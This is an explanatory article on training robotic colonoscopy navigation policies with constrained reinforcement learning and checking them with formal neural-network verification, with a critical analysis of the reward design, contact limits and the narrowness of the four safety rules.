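# Davide Corsi and colleagues on constrained reinforcement learning and formal verification for safe colonoscopy navigation

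## The colonoscopy task and the simulated robot

A colonoscopy examines the large intestine with a flexible endoscope, a long steerable tube with a camera and a light at its tip. Doctors rely on it to find colorectal cancer early. Steering the tube is difficult, and several research groups have tried to automate it. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to steer it through a simulated colon. They then used formal verification, a mathematical check that covers every input in a stated range, to select the few that never broke any of the four safety rules.

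Davide Corsi was finishing a doctorate at the University of Verona at the time of the colonoscopy paper, and moved to the University of California, Irvine, as a postdoctoral researcher in 2024. Corsi describes his research as work on "both sides of safety", meaning training methods that make a robot cautious and verification after training. The surgical side of the project came from Ameya Pore, a doctoral student at Verona and at the Technical University of Catalonia, whose work on flexible surgical robots was part of the European training network ATLAS. The two had already combined learning and verification in 2021, for a robot that pulls soft tissue aside during surgery. Corsi, Luca Marzari and Pore contributed equally to the colonoscopy paper, and Pore was its corresponding author.

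### Colonoscopy and its risks

The clinician inserts the endoscope at the rectum, pushes it round to the caecum (the pouch at the far end of the large intestine), then draws it back slowly while looking for lesions. Most of the difficulty comes during insertion. *Endorobots for Colonoscopy*, a 2021 review of robotic devices, reports that reaching the caecum usually takes under 20 minutes. It describes the sigmoid colon, a loose and mobile stretch just past the rectum, as very hard to navigate and the most painful point.

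*Causes of intraprocedural discomfort in colonoscopy* describes the mechanical cause of the pain. At a sharp bend, the clinician has to push harder, which stretches the colon wall until it resists further stretching. The shaft of the endoscope may then bow sideways instead of sliding forward, so more tube goes in while the tip stays where it is. Clinicians call this looping, and it also raises the risk of perforation, a tear through the colon wall.

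Perforation is rare. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* reports that clinicians in the national screening programme recorded 51 perforations caused by the colonoscopy itself in 63,265 preventive examinations in 2025, or 0.08%. They attributed another 67 to polyp removal. The risk rises steeply with age. In *Prevalence of colonoscopy-related adverse events in older adults aged over 65 years*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2025) pooled population studies and estimated 7.8 perforations per 10,000 colonoscopies in people over 65 and 23.8 in people over 80.

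The steering knobs of an ordinary endoscope move the tip in unintuitive ways, so clinicians need long training, and the work injures their necks and backs. A robotic endoscope might help, because a motorised tip can have simpler controls. In some designs, magnets outside the body move a magnetic tip and the cable trails passively behind it, which ought to remove much of the pushing that produces loops. But if someone has to drive the robot manually, human error and the need for training remain. Researchers therefore want a robot that finds its own way to the caecum under supervision, leaving the clinician free to concentrate on the medical decisions.

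### Steering towards the darkest region

An endoscope has to stay inside the lumen, the open channel of the colon. The light travels with the camera, so nearby tissue looks bright and the far end of the channel looks dark. Most automatic systems therefore steer towards the darkest region of the image by turning the tip until that region is centred. In the simplest version, the size of the turn is proportional to the lumen distance, which is the distance between the dark region and the image centre.

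Steering towards the darkest visible point works on a straight stretch, but at a bend that point is no longer at the centre of the channel. Corsi and colleagues illustrate how a capsule that heads for it drifts towards the inner wall of the turn. If two capsules start from nearly the same position with the same view, the one that follows the line of greatest depth will end up closer to the wall. Eventually the wall may fill the picture. The image is then bright with reflected light, and a controller whose only rule is to centre the dark region has no dark region to steer by. Folds in the wall, breathing and the colon's own contractions cause similar but smaller failures by making the detected lumen jump about or vanish.

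### Reinforcement learning and the simulator

The alternative is to let a controller work out its own steering by practice. Corsi (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, describes reinforcement learning as trial and error driven only by a high-level objective. At each time step the agent (the program in training) receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. The policy is the mapping from observations to actions. Here it is a neural network, and the training algorithm keeps adjusting the network's parameters so as to raise the total reward over a whole run. In symbols, training looks for

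$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[R(\tau)],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a complete run through the colon under that policy, and $R(\tau)$ the sum of the rewards along the way. Nobody labels the correct action for any image. The algorithm in this work is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that keeps each update to the policy small.

The policy can't learn by trial and error inside a patient, so it trains in a simulator. The 2023 paper reuses the one that Pore, Finocchiaro and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Colonoscopy Navigation using End-to-End Deep Visuomotor Control*. Pore (2023) describes its construction in more detail in *Surgical Subtask Automation for Intraluminal Procedures using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Pore and another ATLAS researcher built three-dimensional meshes from public CT scans of patients' colons. They textured the inner surface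 with real endoscopy photographs stitched together, and added veins extracted from the same photographs. SOFA, an open-source library for medical simulation, computes how the tissue deforms when something presses on it. The rendering is as important as the mechanics because the policy steers by brightness. Unity, a game engine, draws the camera's view, including the shine of the wall under the light and the darkening at the edges of the picture.

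The four colon models differ in length and in the number of bends sharper than 90 degrees. The robot is a rigid capsule with a camera, 36 mm long and 14 mm across, weighing 20 g. It represents the tip of a magnetically guided endoscope. Pore and colleagues left out the cable behind the tip because its many points of contact with the wall could have made the simulation unstable. The omission is understandable, but without a shaft that can bow, the simulator cannot reproduce looping, the main source of pain in a real colonoscopy, so it cannot be used to test whether a robot would loop less.

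### The 2022 user study

Pore and colleagues first used the simulator to compare a learned controller with people. Their controller took in the camera image at 128 by 128 pixels and had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one time step to the next. It earned reward for keeping the detected lumen near the centre of the image, lost a point at every step with no lumen detected, and got 10 points for reaching the end of the colon. The capsule moved forward at 10 mm/s while the detector found a lumen in the image. Otherwise, it only turned to search for one.

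Twenty endoscopists, each with more than four years of experience, steered the same capsule with a PlayStation joystick. They practised on the easiest colon and then attempted the three harder ones. Pore and colleagues compared them with ten agents, each trained on the easiest colon from a different random starting point and tested on the others. Insertion time and distance travelled were about equal, though they varied more among the endoscopists. The agents kept the lumen better centred and caused significantly fewer perforations.

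Pore and colleagues counted any 3 cm displacement of the colon wall as a perforation, because tests on human rectal tissue had put its maximum stretch at 62% and the model colons average 5 cm across. By this measure, the agents averaged 0.5 perforations on the easiest colon and 3.3, 5 and 4.6 on the three harder ones. A second set of agents, which trained for just as long but spent the last third of the time on the first of the harder colons, averaged 3.3, 4.6 and 3 on the three harder colons. The experts did worse than the agents.

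These numbers cannot be clinical tears, since the Czech figure is fewer than one perforation per thousand examinations. Either the threshold is too strict or people push a simulated colon much harder than they would a patient's. Pore and colleagues mention that clinicians tend to press on the wall at tight bends, a habit that comes from the stiffness of real endoscopes. It seems best to read the count as the number of hard pushes. The comparison is still a little unfair to the doctors, who had one practice colon, while each agent had 1.5 million time steps in the same simulator. The absolute count matters more for the later work, because a controller that matched experts on speed and did better on wall contact still pushed the wall past its own safety threshold several times per colon.

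In a second experiment, twenty novices with no endoscopy experience supervised two automatic controllers, the learned one and a rule-based one that centred the dark region. They could take over with the joystick whenever they saw unsafe behaviour, such as a collision with the wall or a reversal of direction. They overrode the learned controller 0.1 times on average and the rule-based one 5 times. The controllers could also send requests for help, which happened 0.05 times on average with the learned one and 2.5 times with the rule-based one. The difference in requests is partly due to the design, since the learned controller had 50 time steps to search for a lost lumen before it alerted the human, while the rule-based one sent an alert as soon as detection failed. On a standard workload questionnaire, where lower is easier, the novices scored the learned controller at 13, the rule-based one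 at 38 and fully manual steering at 47.

These figures show that the learned controller was easy to supervise, but they are weaker evidence that it was safe, because an override count measures what a beginner recognises as dangerous on a screen. When the controller ran on its own through the same three colons, it averaged between 3 and 5 perforations on each. Yet novices who could step in at any collision almost never did, presumably because they did not notice the hard pushes or did not think them worth interrupting.

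### Inputs, actions and reward in the 2023 paper

The 2022 controller did away with the rigid steering rule but still relied on the lumen detector to compute its reward and determine when to move. Pore and colleagues listed this hand-built detector as a limitation of their work. Corsi and colleagues removed the detector and simplified nearly everything else.

Corsi and colleagues reduce the camera image to a grid of 4 by 4 squares. Each square holds one number between 0 and 1, the average brightness of its pixels, and the policy receives only these 16 numbers. (The 2022 image had 16,384 pixels, or 1,024 for every square of the new grid.) The main advantage of the grid is that it makes verification feasible. Checking a neural network over all possible inputs takes a lot of computation, and an impractical amount when the input is a full image. Pore adds that the grid makes safety rules easier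 to write, since "the wall is close on the left" becomes a statement about a few of the 16 numbers. However, the policy cannot distinguish two scenes that have the same 16 averages, and a small fold in the wall changes an average only slightly.

The network has 16 inputs and 5 outputs, one for each action: up, down, left, right and straight on. The first four rotate the tip. Corsi and colleagues give the size of the rotation as "a fixed angle of 0.017 rad/s", which confuses an angle with a rate. 0.017 radians is about one degree. If the tip turned one degree per second at the capsule's forward speed of 3 mm/s, its turning circle would have a radius of nearly 18 cm, far too large for a colon 5 cm wide unless the wall turned the capsule. They more likely mean one degree per time step.

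The capsule moves forward at a constant speed, which may be the most consequential choice in the design. The "straight on" action only sets the rotation to zero, and no action stops the capsule or backs it up. The 2022 controller halted when it lost the lumen, so it could look around before going on. The 2023 policy can only choose a direction in which to keep advancing, even when the wall fills the camera's view. The safety rules can therefore forbid a turn towards a brightly lit side of the image, but they can't require the capsule to stop.

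The reward at time step $t$ has three cases:

$$R_t=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the capsule reaches the end of the colon}\\ -0.01 & \text{if it touches the wall}\\ -0.001\cdot dist_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $dist_t$ is the remaining distance along the centre line of the colon, measured without a lumen detector, using checkpoints that the researchers set up before training. This distance is available in a simulator but generally not on a real endoscope, and the policy needs it only during training. The third case gives a small penalty at every step, which shrinks as the capsule advances, so the agent does best by reaching the end quickly.

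It is harder to tell how strongly the formula discourages touching the wall. As printed, its cases are mutually exclusive, so a step spent against the wall incurs a flat penalty of 0.01 and no distance penalty. Corsi and colleagues do not give the unit of distance. With a metre of colon to go, the penalty for a step without contact would be 0.1 if the unit is the centimetre, ten times the penalty for touching the wall, but 0.001 if it is the metre. Their description of the formula calls the distance term an "additional" penalty, so perhaps the code adds the two and contact always increases the penalty. Even then the increase is slight, since it would take a thousand time steps of contact to cancel the 10 points for finishing. In the constrained version of their training, Corsi and colleagues also put a separate limit on contact.

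## Limiting wall contact during training

The reward slightly discourages wall contact but does not limit it. Corsi and colleagues add a limit as a soft constraint, which training aims to meet on average and single actions may break. Their four safety rules, which forbid steering towards a brightly lit side of the image, are hard constraints and must hold for every input they cover. Corsi's thesis illustrates the difference with a racing car. The driver should normally follow the ideal line but may leave it to overtake or to cope with heavy rain, so keeping to the line is a soft constraint. Driving straight into an obstacle is never acceptable, so the ban on it is a hard constraint.

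Training tolerates some wall contact, even though the danger is a tear in the wall. Corsi argues that training can't deliver zero violations, because it adjusts the network in small numerical steps and ends with an approximation of the best policy, which will sometimes break the requirement. Corsi also doesn't want zero violations at this stage. The soft constraint guides learning, and verification provides the guarantee afterwards. A program that blocked every forbidden action during training would enforce the requirement, but it would also restrict what the agent can try. Corsi cites work in which such restrictions produced overcautious policies that tended to do nothing. A capsule that never stops moving will also probably touch the wall, because the colon folds and bends.

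### Fixed penalties and limits

One way to discourage wall contact is to subtract a penalty from the reward, giving $r_t - w\,c_t$, where $c_t$ records contact and $w$ is a weight fixed before training. The weight is hard to choose, because the agent keeps touching the wall if $w$ is too small and learns little besides avoiding contact if it is too large. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right weight from a safety requirement before training.

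OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fine. With a constraint, the designers choose an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a network that had to do without at least half of its parameters. Finding a suitable penalty weight by hand took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needs only one. They also show that sometimes no weight works. Suppose the task is to minimise $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$. If one instead minimises $\cos x + w\sin x$,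 every weight below 1 gives $x=\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives $x=0$, which is stricter than necessary.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a preference. Wall contact is a soft constraint in Corsi's sense, but it is more than a preference because its average must stay below a stated limit.

### The constrained problem

Researchers usually write such problems as constrained Markov decision processes. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, separate from the reward, and a limit on the expected total cost.

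For the capsule, the cost $c_t$ is 1 at every time step in contact with the wall and 0 otherwise. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ over a run and $J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t c_t\right]$ for its expected number of contact steps. Training then has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad d=500.$$

Corsi and colleagues chose the limit of 500 contact steps per run to balance the capsule's safety against its reward, not from data on tissue damage. They still had to pick a number, as they would with a penalty weight, but a number of contact steps is easier to interpret. They don't give the length of a time step, which would make the limit clearer still. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, for example, the limit would allow 50 seconds of contact per run, enough time for the capsule to advance 15 cm.

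### How the algorithm finds the weight

PPO can only maximise a single quantity, so the constraint has to become part of the objective. The usual tool is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one step of contact. To see why this works, fix a policy and choose the $\lambda$ that makes $\mathcal{L}$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, $J_C-d$ is positive, and a growing $\lambda$ drives $\mathcal{L}$ down without bound. If the policy keeps within the limit, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so the best choice is $\lambda=0$ and only $J_r$ remains. A policy that breaks the limit therefore scores minus infinity, and any other policy scores its ordinary reward. Maximising that score over policies gives back the constrained problem:

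$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda).$$

Corsi and colleagues print the two operations in the reverse order, with a minimum over policies and a maximum over $\lambda$. Taken literally, their formula selects the policy with the lowest reward among those that do not stay below the limit. This is almost certainly a notation error. The min-max order is correct when the policy minimises a task cost, as it does in *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022). Corsi's thesis has the right order for rewards.

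In practice, the algorithm alternates between two updates. It estimates the cost from recent runs and adjusts the multiplier,

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. Then it improves the policy with PPO, using $J_r-\lambda J_C$ as the objective. (The term $\lambda d$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the policy.) Ray and colleagues introduced this combination as PPO-Lagrangian, and Corsi and colleagues call it L-PPO.

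To illustrate with invented values, let $\lambda=0.03$ and $\eta=0.0001$. If the runs average 700 contact steps, 200 over the limit of 500, $\lambda$ rises by 0.02 to 0.05 and the next policy update puts more weight on avoiding the wall. If the average then falls to 450, 50 under the limit, $\lambda$ drops by 0.005 to 0.045. If the average stays below 500, $\lambda$ eventually reaches zero and the extra penalty for contact disappears.

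L-PPO keeps the original reward, including its hand-set penalty of 0.01 for touching the wall. It therefore penalizes contact twice, once with a fixed weight and once with a weight that changes according to how far contact exceeds the limit.

Adjusting the multiplier during training can make training unstable. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is too high, so it may be far too large by the time the policy meets the constraint. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the resulting oscillation and overshoot in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, and researchers were still trying to reduce the oscillation in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026). In the thesis, Corsi stabilizes a related algorithm by starting $\lambda$ at zero, updating it at a tenth of the policy's learning rate, and delaying those updates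 until the agent succeeds in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes. The colonoscopy paper mentions none of these adjustments.

### Long contacts under an average limit

The limit applies to the average over many runs, so a policy can meet it despite a very bad run. Suppose a policy touches the wall for 300 steps in each of nine runs and for 2,000 steps in the tenth. Its average of 470 meets the limit, even though the 2,000 steps could be one unbroken push against the same piece of colon. The multiplier would not increase, because it depends only on the average.

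Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this effect in simulated robots that had to reach goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25 per run. On one task, Constrained Policy Optimization met the limit with an average of 19, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on the same task, averaging 55 overall and 229 in its worst tenth of runs. These tasks have little in common with navigating a colon, but PPO-Lagrangian is the same type of algorithm as L-PPO. Corsi and colleagues do not report the cost of their worst runs.

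Sootla and colleagues propose a stricter approach, in which the policy receives the remaining cost allowance for the current run as an input and is penalised heavily once the allowance is gone. For the capsule, this would turn 500 into a limit on each run and add a seventeenth input to the network. The fix may not be easy, because when Tetteh and Fleming tried the idea on tasks with dense hazards, the robots largely stopped earning reward before their worst runs came within the limit.

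### Training results

Corsi and colleagues trained both algorithms on the hardest of the four colons and plotted the average of ten training runs for each, with different random seeds. PPO and L-PPO reached similar rewards by about episode 400. L-PPO's average cost was below 500 by about episode 300, while PPO's stayed above 500.

So L-PPO limited wall contact as intended, apparently with little loss of performance. This is not typical. Across the 18 benchmark tasks that Ray and colleagues used, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average excess over the cost limit to 2.6% of PPO's, but it also reduced the reward to 24% of PPO's. Perhaps avoiding the wall and reaching the end of the colon require mostly the same steering, or perhaps the 500-step limit is generous. Results for several values of $d$ would help distinguish between these explanations.

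Corsi and colleagues trained plain PPO with only the small fixed penalty for wall contact and did not try larger ones. Their experiment shows that L-PPO can find an adequate penalty by itself, but not that it would outperform a well-chosen fixed penalty.

Both algorithms reached the end of all four colons in every trial. Corsi and colleagues then compared how far the tip travelled, as a fraction of the length of the colon's centre line. They included a version of PPO trained with the 2022 reward for keeping the lumen centred.

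| Colon model | L-PPO | PPO | PPO, lumen-centring reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon 0 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Colon 1 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Colon 2 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Colon 3 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

L-PPO took the shortest path on three colons and the longest on Colon 0, the simplest. Corsi and colleagues could not determine why it did worse there, and they describe the three methods' performance as equivalent. That seems right, since they give no measure of spread and the L-PPO figures come from one of the few policies that later passed verification rather than a typical one. The table mainly shows that the capsule can navigate without a reward for centring the lumen.

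A short path is not evidence of safety either. Every figure in the table is below 1, which means the capsule cut the inside of bends, where the wall is closest. Contact counts would be better evidence, but Corsi and colleagues report them only for training, so it is unknown whether L-PPO also stayed below 500 contact steps on the other three colons.

### Contact and force

The cost used for L-PPO counts a light graze and a hard push equally, although they affect the patient very differently. In *Reducing applied force in colonoscopy using a novel soft robotic colonoscope*, Ahmed, Borvorntanajanya and colleagues (2025) had nine endoscopists pass a standard colonoscope through a model of the left colon. The force averaged 2.82 N at the rectum and 1.45 N at the sigmoid colon, but peaked at about 19 N at both. *Exerting Forces and Wall Load during Duodenoscopy for ERCP* cites a test in which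 the end of an endoscope perforated a pig's colon at 14.1 N. A 20 g capsule resting on the wall presses with only about 0.2 N. Under this cost, 400 steps of resting contact count forty times as much as a dangerous push that lasts 10 steps.

Contact can also help an endoscope reach its target. Ng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Contact-Aided Navigation of Flexible Robotic Endoscope Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated endoscope to reach targets on the stomach wall. The stomach is so wide that the shaft floats in the cavity, and the tip can't reach some targets unless the endoscope braces against the wall. A policy trained in empty space reached 98.3% of its targets there but only 26.2% in a stationary stomach. Policies trained in the stomach with contact forces as an input reached 100%. When the stomach moved, as it does with breathing, those policies still reached every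 target, while the success rate of a policy trained in the stationary stomach without force information fell to 81.5%.

This is a difficulty for any rule that treats all contact as harmful, but it doesn't apply directly to the capsule. The colon is narrow, and the simulated capsule has no shaft that needs support. The policy with the 26.2% success rate had also never encountered a stomach wall in training, so it had not learned to limit contact with one. Ng and colleagues did not penalise force. The force rose as the tip neared its target, and they say the method still needs work to minimise the risk of tissue injury.

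A cost that grows with force would deal with both problems, because it could permit bracing while discouraging hard pushes. *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Two Device Navigation of Cerebral Vessels* (2025) reports a related experiment in simulated blood vessels that added the force at the guidewire's tip to the reward. Mean forces fell. The success rate dropped from 93% to 78% in one version of the training and rose from 88% to 96% in another, so the effect on navigation is hard to predict. In the colon simulator, a graded cost could be based on how far the capsule displaced the wall, which the 2022 study had already measured.

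Discouraging light contact still has some merit for a robot that steers by sight. *BiliVLA* (2026), a study of endoscope navigation in the bile ducts, treats wall contact as unsafe because tissue too close to the camera blocks or degrades the view, and trains the robot to back away. The capsule in the colon can't back away, and its contact cost is the same whether its side slides along the wall or its camera presses into it. The four safety rules deal with the camera's view directly.

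## Checking every policy against four safety rules

Each safety rule concerns one side of the image. If the top is bright and the rest is dark, the policy must not steer up. The rules for down, left and right follow the same pattern. Corsi and colleagues count a square as bright if its value is between 0.8 and 1, which they take to mean that the wall is close, and as dark if its value is between 0 and 0.6, which they take to mean open space.

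The policy receives the grid as a list of 16 numbers, from $x_0$ at the upper left to $x_{15}$ at the lower right. Pore specifies that the bright squares are the row or column on the side of the nearby wall, presumably the outermost one. If the numbers run along the rows, the "up" rule in full is

$$x_0,\dots,x_3\in[0.8,\,1]\ \text{ and }\ x_4,\dots,x_{15}\in[0,\,0.6]\ \Longrightarrow\ \text{action}\neq\text{up}.$$

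The rule allows the other four actions because Corsi and colleagues wanted to exclude only the most harmful one and let the policy choose how to navigate the bend.

The network gives each of the five actions a score, and the rule holds if "up" never has the highest score on any input in the range. During training, PPO picks actions at random, favoring those with higher scores, so that the agent explores. The proof covers a robot only if it instead always takes the highest-scoring action.

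### Searching for a counterexample

A verifier checks the rule by searching for an input that breaks it, which here means 16 numbers within the stated ranges that give "up" the highest score. If it finds such a counterexample, the result is SAT ("satisfiable") and the policy violates the rule. If it proves that none exists, the result is UNSAT and the rule holds for every input in those ranges.

Testing the policy on many images is simpler but can't give the same assurance. Trying ten brightness levels in each of the 16 squares would require $10^{16}$ inputs, which would take about 317 years at a million inputs per second. The test would still miss every value between those levels. Random testing could also miss violations. If a policy broke the rule only when every square's brightness lay in one particular tenth of its range, a random input would land in that region once in $10^{16}$ tries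 on average.

Simulator runs have a similar weakness, since they test a policy only on the images the capsule happens to encounter. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli argue in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that total reward and success rate, the usual measures of a trained agent, do not reflect rare inputs that cause bad decisions, because ordinary testing seldom finds them.

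Corsi and colleagues show two inputs to one of their PPO policies that differ only in the sixth square, by 0.1. The "up" rule covers both inputs, but the policy obeys it on the first and steers up towards the bright wall on the second. The sixth square is in the second row, so the rule requires it to be dark. A tester who had tried the first input would have had little reason to suspect that the policy would break the rule on the second.

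Corsi and colleagues present this as a sign of how fragile neural networks are. That seems a little harsh, because any controller that chooses among five actions has to switch between them somewhere, and a small change in the input will change its choice at that point. The fault is that this policy switches to "up" in a region where "up" is forbidden.

The verifier can be too strict. It checks every combination of values in the range, including images that no colon would produce, such as a chequerboard of 0 and 0.6 beneath a bright top row, so a policy can fail because of an image it would never receive. But at least some of the violations were more than theoretical. Corsi and colleagues marked where a PPO policy broke the rules in one colon model, and many of these places were at sharp bends, where steering matters most.

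### Proving that no counterexample exists

A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs because it calculates with whole ranges at once. Take a toy policy with a single input $x$ between 0.8 and 1 and only two actions, whose scores are

$$\text{up}=x-0.5,\qquad \text{down}=x-0.35.$$

The rule to prove is that "up" never wins. The verifier works out the lowest and highest value of each score:

| Range of $x$ | Score of "up" | Score of "down" |
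|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.65 |

Over the full range, the score bounds for "up" and "down" overlap between 0.45 and 0.50, so they don't rule out "up" scoring higher for some $x$. When the range is split at 0.9, the highest possible score for "up" in each half is below the lowest possible score for "down", so "down" scores higher for every $x$ from 0.8 to 1. Verification methods can in this way guarantee a property over an infinite set of inputs, as Landers and Doryab note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*.

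The two ranges in the first row overlap because they don't reflect that both scores depend on the same $x$. "Up" reaches 0.50 only at $x=1$, where "down" is 0.65. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that "down" leads by 0.15 everywhere, so a verifier that keeps the formulas can finish without a split. In an example from Corsi's thesis, plain ranges put the output of a small two-input network between 3 and 43. Carrying the formulas forward as far as possible narrowed this to between 6 and 40.

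Real networks are harder to verify because they are not linear. In the type Corsi's thesis concentrates on, each hidden node adds up its inputs and then applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If the sum could be either positive or negative, no single straight line describes the node's output. The verifier has to enclose the output between two lines, and the gap between them loosens the bounds on the final scores.

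Corsi and colleagues used a tool called VeriNet, which works with such formulas. Henriksen and Lomuscio describe its procedure in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*. VeriNet first calculates bounds on the scores, then checks whether they allow any input that breaks the rule. If they don't, the proof is complete. If they do, VeriNet runs the suspect input through the actual network, because loose bounds can raise a false alarm. If the alarm is false, VeriNet follows the slope of the scores from that input to search for a real counterexample.

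If this search also fails, VeriNet picks the hidden node whose uncertainty most affects the scores and splits the problem into two cases, one where the node's sum is positive and one where it is negative. The node is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten, and VeriNet repeats the procedure on both. This differs from the toy example, which split the range of the input.

With $N$ ReLU nodes there are at most $2^N$ cases, so the procedure will always reach an answer given enough time. For 64 nodes, that limit is about $1.8\times10^{19}$, and verification is practical only because most problems need far fewer splits. Henriksen and Lomuscio verified some properties of an image classifier with more than 50,000 nodes. A policy with 16 inputs should be much easier to verify.

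The first version of the method could only check that one chosen output always scores higher than all the others. The colonoscopy rules require only that "up" never scores highest. The highest-scoring action can be any of the other four and can vary from one image to the next. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* extended the method to such conditions and improved how it chooses which node to split.

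VeriNet's proofs do not account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, so even in a policy that passes, two nearly equal scores could in principle come out in the wrong order. Henriksen and Lomuscio knew of no published case where this had affected the kind of check they were doing.

### Selecting from thousands of policies

Verification only accepts or rejects a policy, so Corsi and colleagues needed many candidates. Training runs that start from different random parameters produce different networks, even if everything else is the same. Corsi justifies model selection by arguing that training can make violations rare without eliminating them, so a few policies in a large enough group of well-trained ones will probably have none.

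Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of the four colon models, but they do not say whether that was per method or in total. They kept the best 300 from each method, judged by how often a policy reached the end of the colon in 100 consecutive trials and how few collisions it had. They then used VeriNet to check each of these 600 policies against all four rules. All the work ran on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

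| Rule | PPO policies that broke it | L-PPO policies that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 300 of 300 | 221 of 300 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| **Passed all four rules** | **0** | **3** |

All 600 policies had been among the best performers in the simulator, but 597 broke at least one rule. Good results in simulation were therefore almost no indication that a policy would pass, which is a strong argument for verifying policies before using them.

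Corsi and colleagues also conclude that L-PPO's limit on wall contact reduces violations of the hard constraints, and they take the three passing policies as evidence that their combined method works. They do not test the counts statistically. An independent analysis supports the first conclusion for most of the rules, but it provides weaker support for the second, which is based on comparing three passing policies with none.

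No PPO policy could pass all four rules because all 300 broke the "up" rule. L-PPO's three successes are also very few. If the two methods were equally likely to produce a passing policy, and three of the 600 passed, all three would come from L-PPO about 12% of the time, roughly the chance of three heads in three coin tosses.

The counts for single rules are better evidence. L-PPO had 79 fewer violations of the "up" rule and 48 fewer of the "down" rule, differences far too large to be chance. The drop of 27 on the "left" rule is also unlikely to be chance, but the drop on the "right" rule, from 167 to 161, easily could be. So limiting wall contact seems to have taught the policies to steer away from bright walls, even though the training cost didn't include brightness. But 99% of the L-PPO policies still broke at least one rule.

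Only three of the 300 L-PPO policies passed all four rules, fewer than the pass rates for the individual rules would suggest. Those rates were 26% for "up", 34% for "down", 82% for "left" and 46% for "right". If the results for each rule were independent, about ten policies would have passed all four. The rules may conflict to some extent in practice. A network can satisfy the "up" rule by giving "up" a low score everywhere, but another action must then score highest, and the network may choose it even when that side is bright.

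Corsi and colleagues find PPO's complete failure on the "up" rule hard to interpret. They suggest that the capsule rarely saw a bright upper wall during training, so it had little chance to learn the right response. This is plausible, and it might also explain why the "left" and "right" rules gave such different results even though they are mirror images. Every policy trained on the same colon, which may bend more often in some directions than in others. Corsi and colleagues could check this by counting how often each kind of view appeared during training, or by training on mirrored copies of the colon.

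### Dangers outside the four rules

Corsi and colleagues describe the three passing policies as "completely safe". They are completely safe only with respect to the four rules, which cover a narrow set of images. If every combination of 16 brightness values were equally likely, the share covered by the rules would be

$$4\times0.2^4\times0.6^{12}\approx0.000014,$$

or about 14 inputs in a million. Real images are not spread evenly, and the share of real views covered could be much higher, but Corsi and colleagues do not report it.

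Part of the difficulty is the gap between the two brightness ranges. A square with a value of 0.7 is neither bright nor dark, and one such square anywhere in the grid makes all four rules inapplicable. This may happen often, because brightness tends to fade gradually across a curved wall, whereas the "up" rule applies only if it drops from at least 0.8 in the top row to at most 0.6 in the row below. The rules can also miss a wall at the upper left. If the wall brightens both the top row and the left column, neither the "up" rule nor the "left" rule applies, because each requires the squares outside its own row or column to be dark.

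The rules also don't cover the case where the whole image is bright, which happens when the capsule faces the wall at close range. This is probably the most dangerous view, but a policy can respond to it with any of its five actions and still pass.

The rules also never forbid "straight on". When the top of the image is bright, a policy that chooses "straight on" obeys the "up" rule, even if the capsule is already heading for the wall. The capsule moves forward whatever the policy chooses, so even a correct decision may come too late to prevent a collision.

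Some of these gaps would be easy to close in principle. Corsi and colleagues point out that the verifier can check any set of rules, so they could lower the brightness threshold or forbid "straight on" when the centre of the image is bright. Fewer policies would then pass. Only three of the 300 are left, so a single stricter or additional rule could eliminate them all, and the researchers would have to train many more candidates or improve the training.

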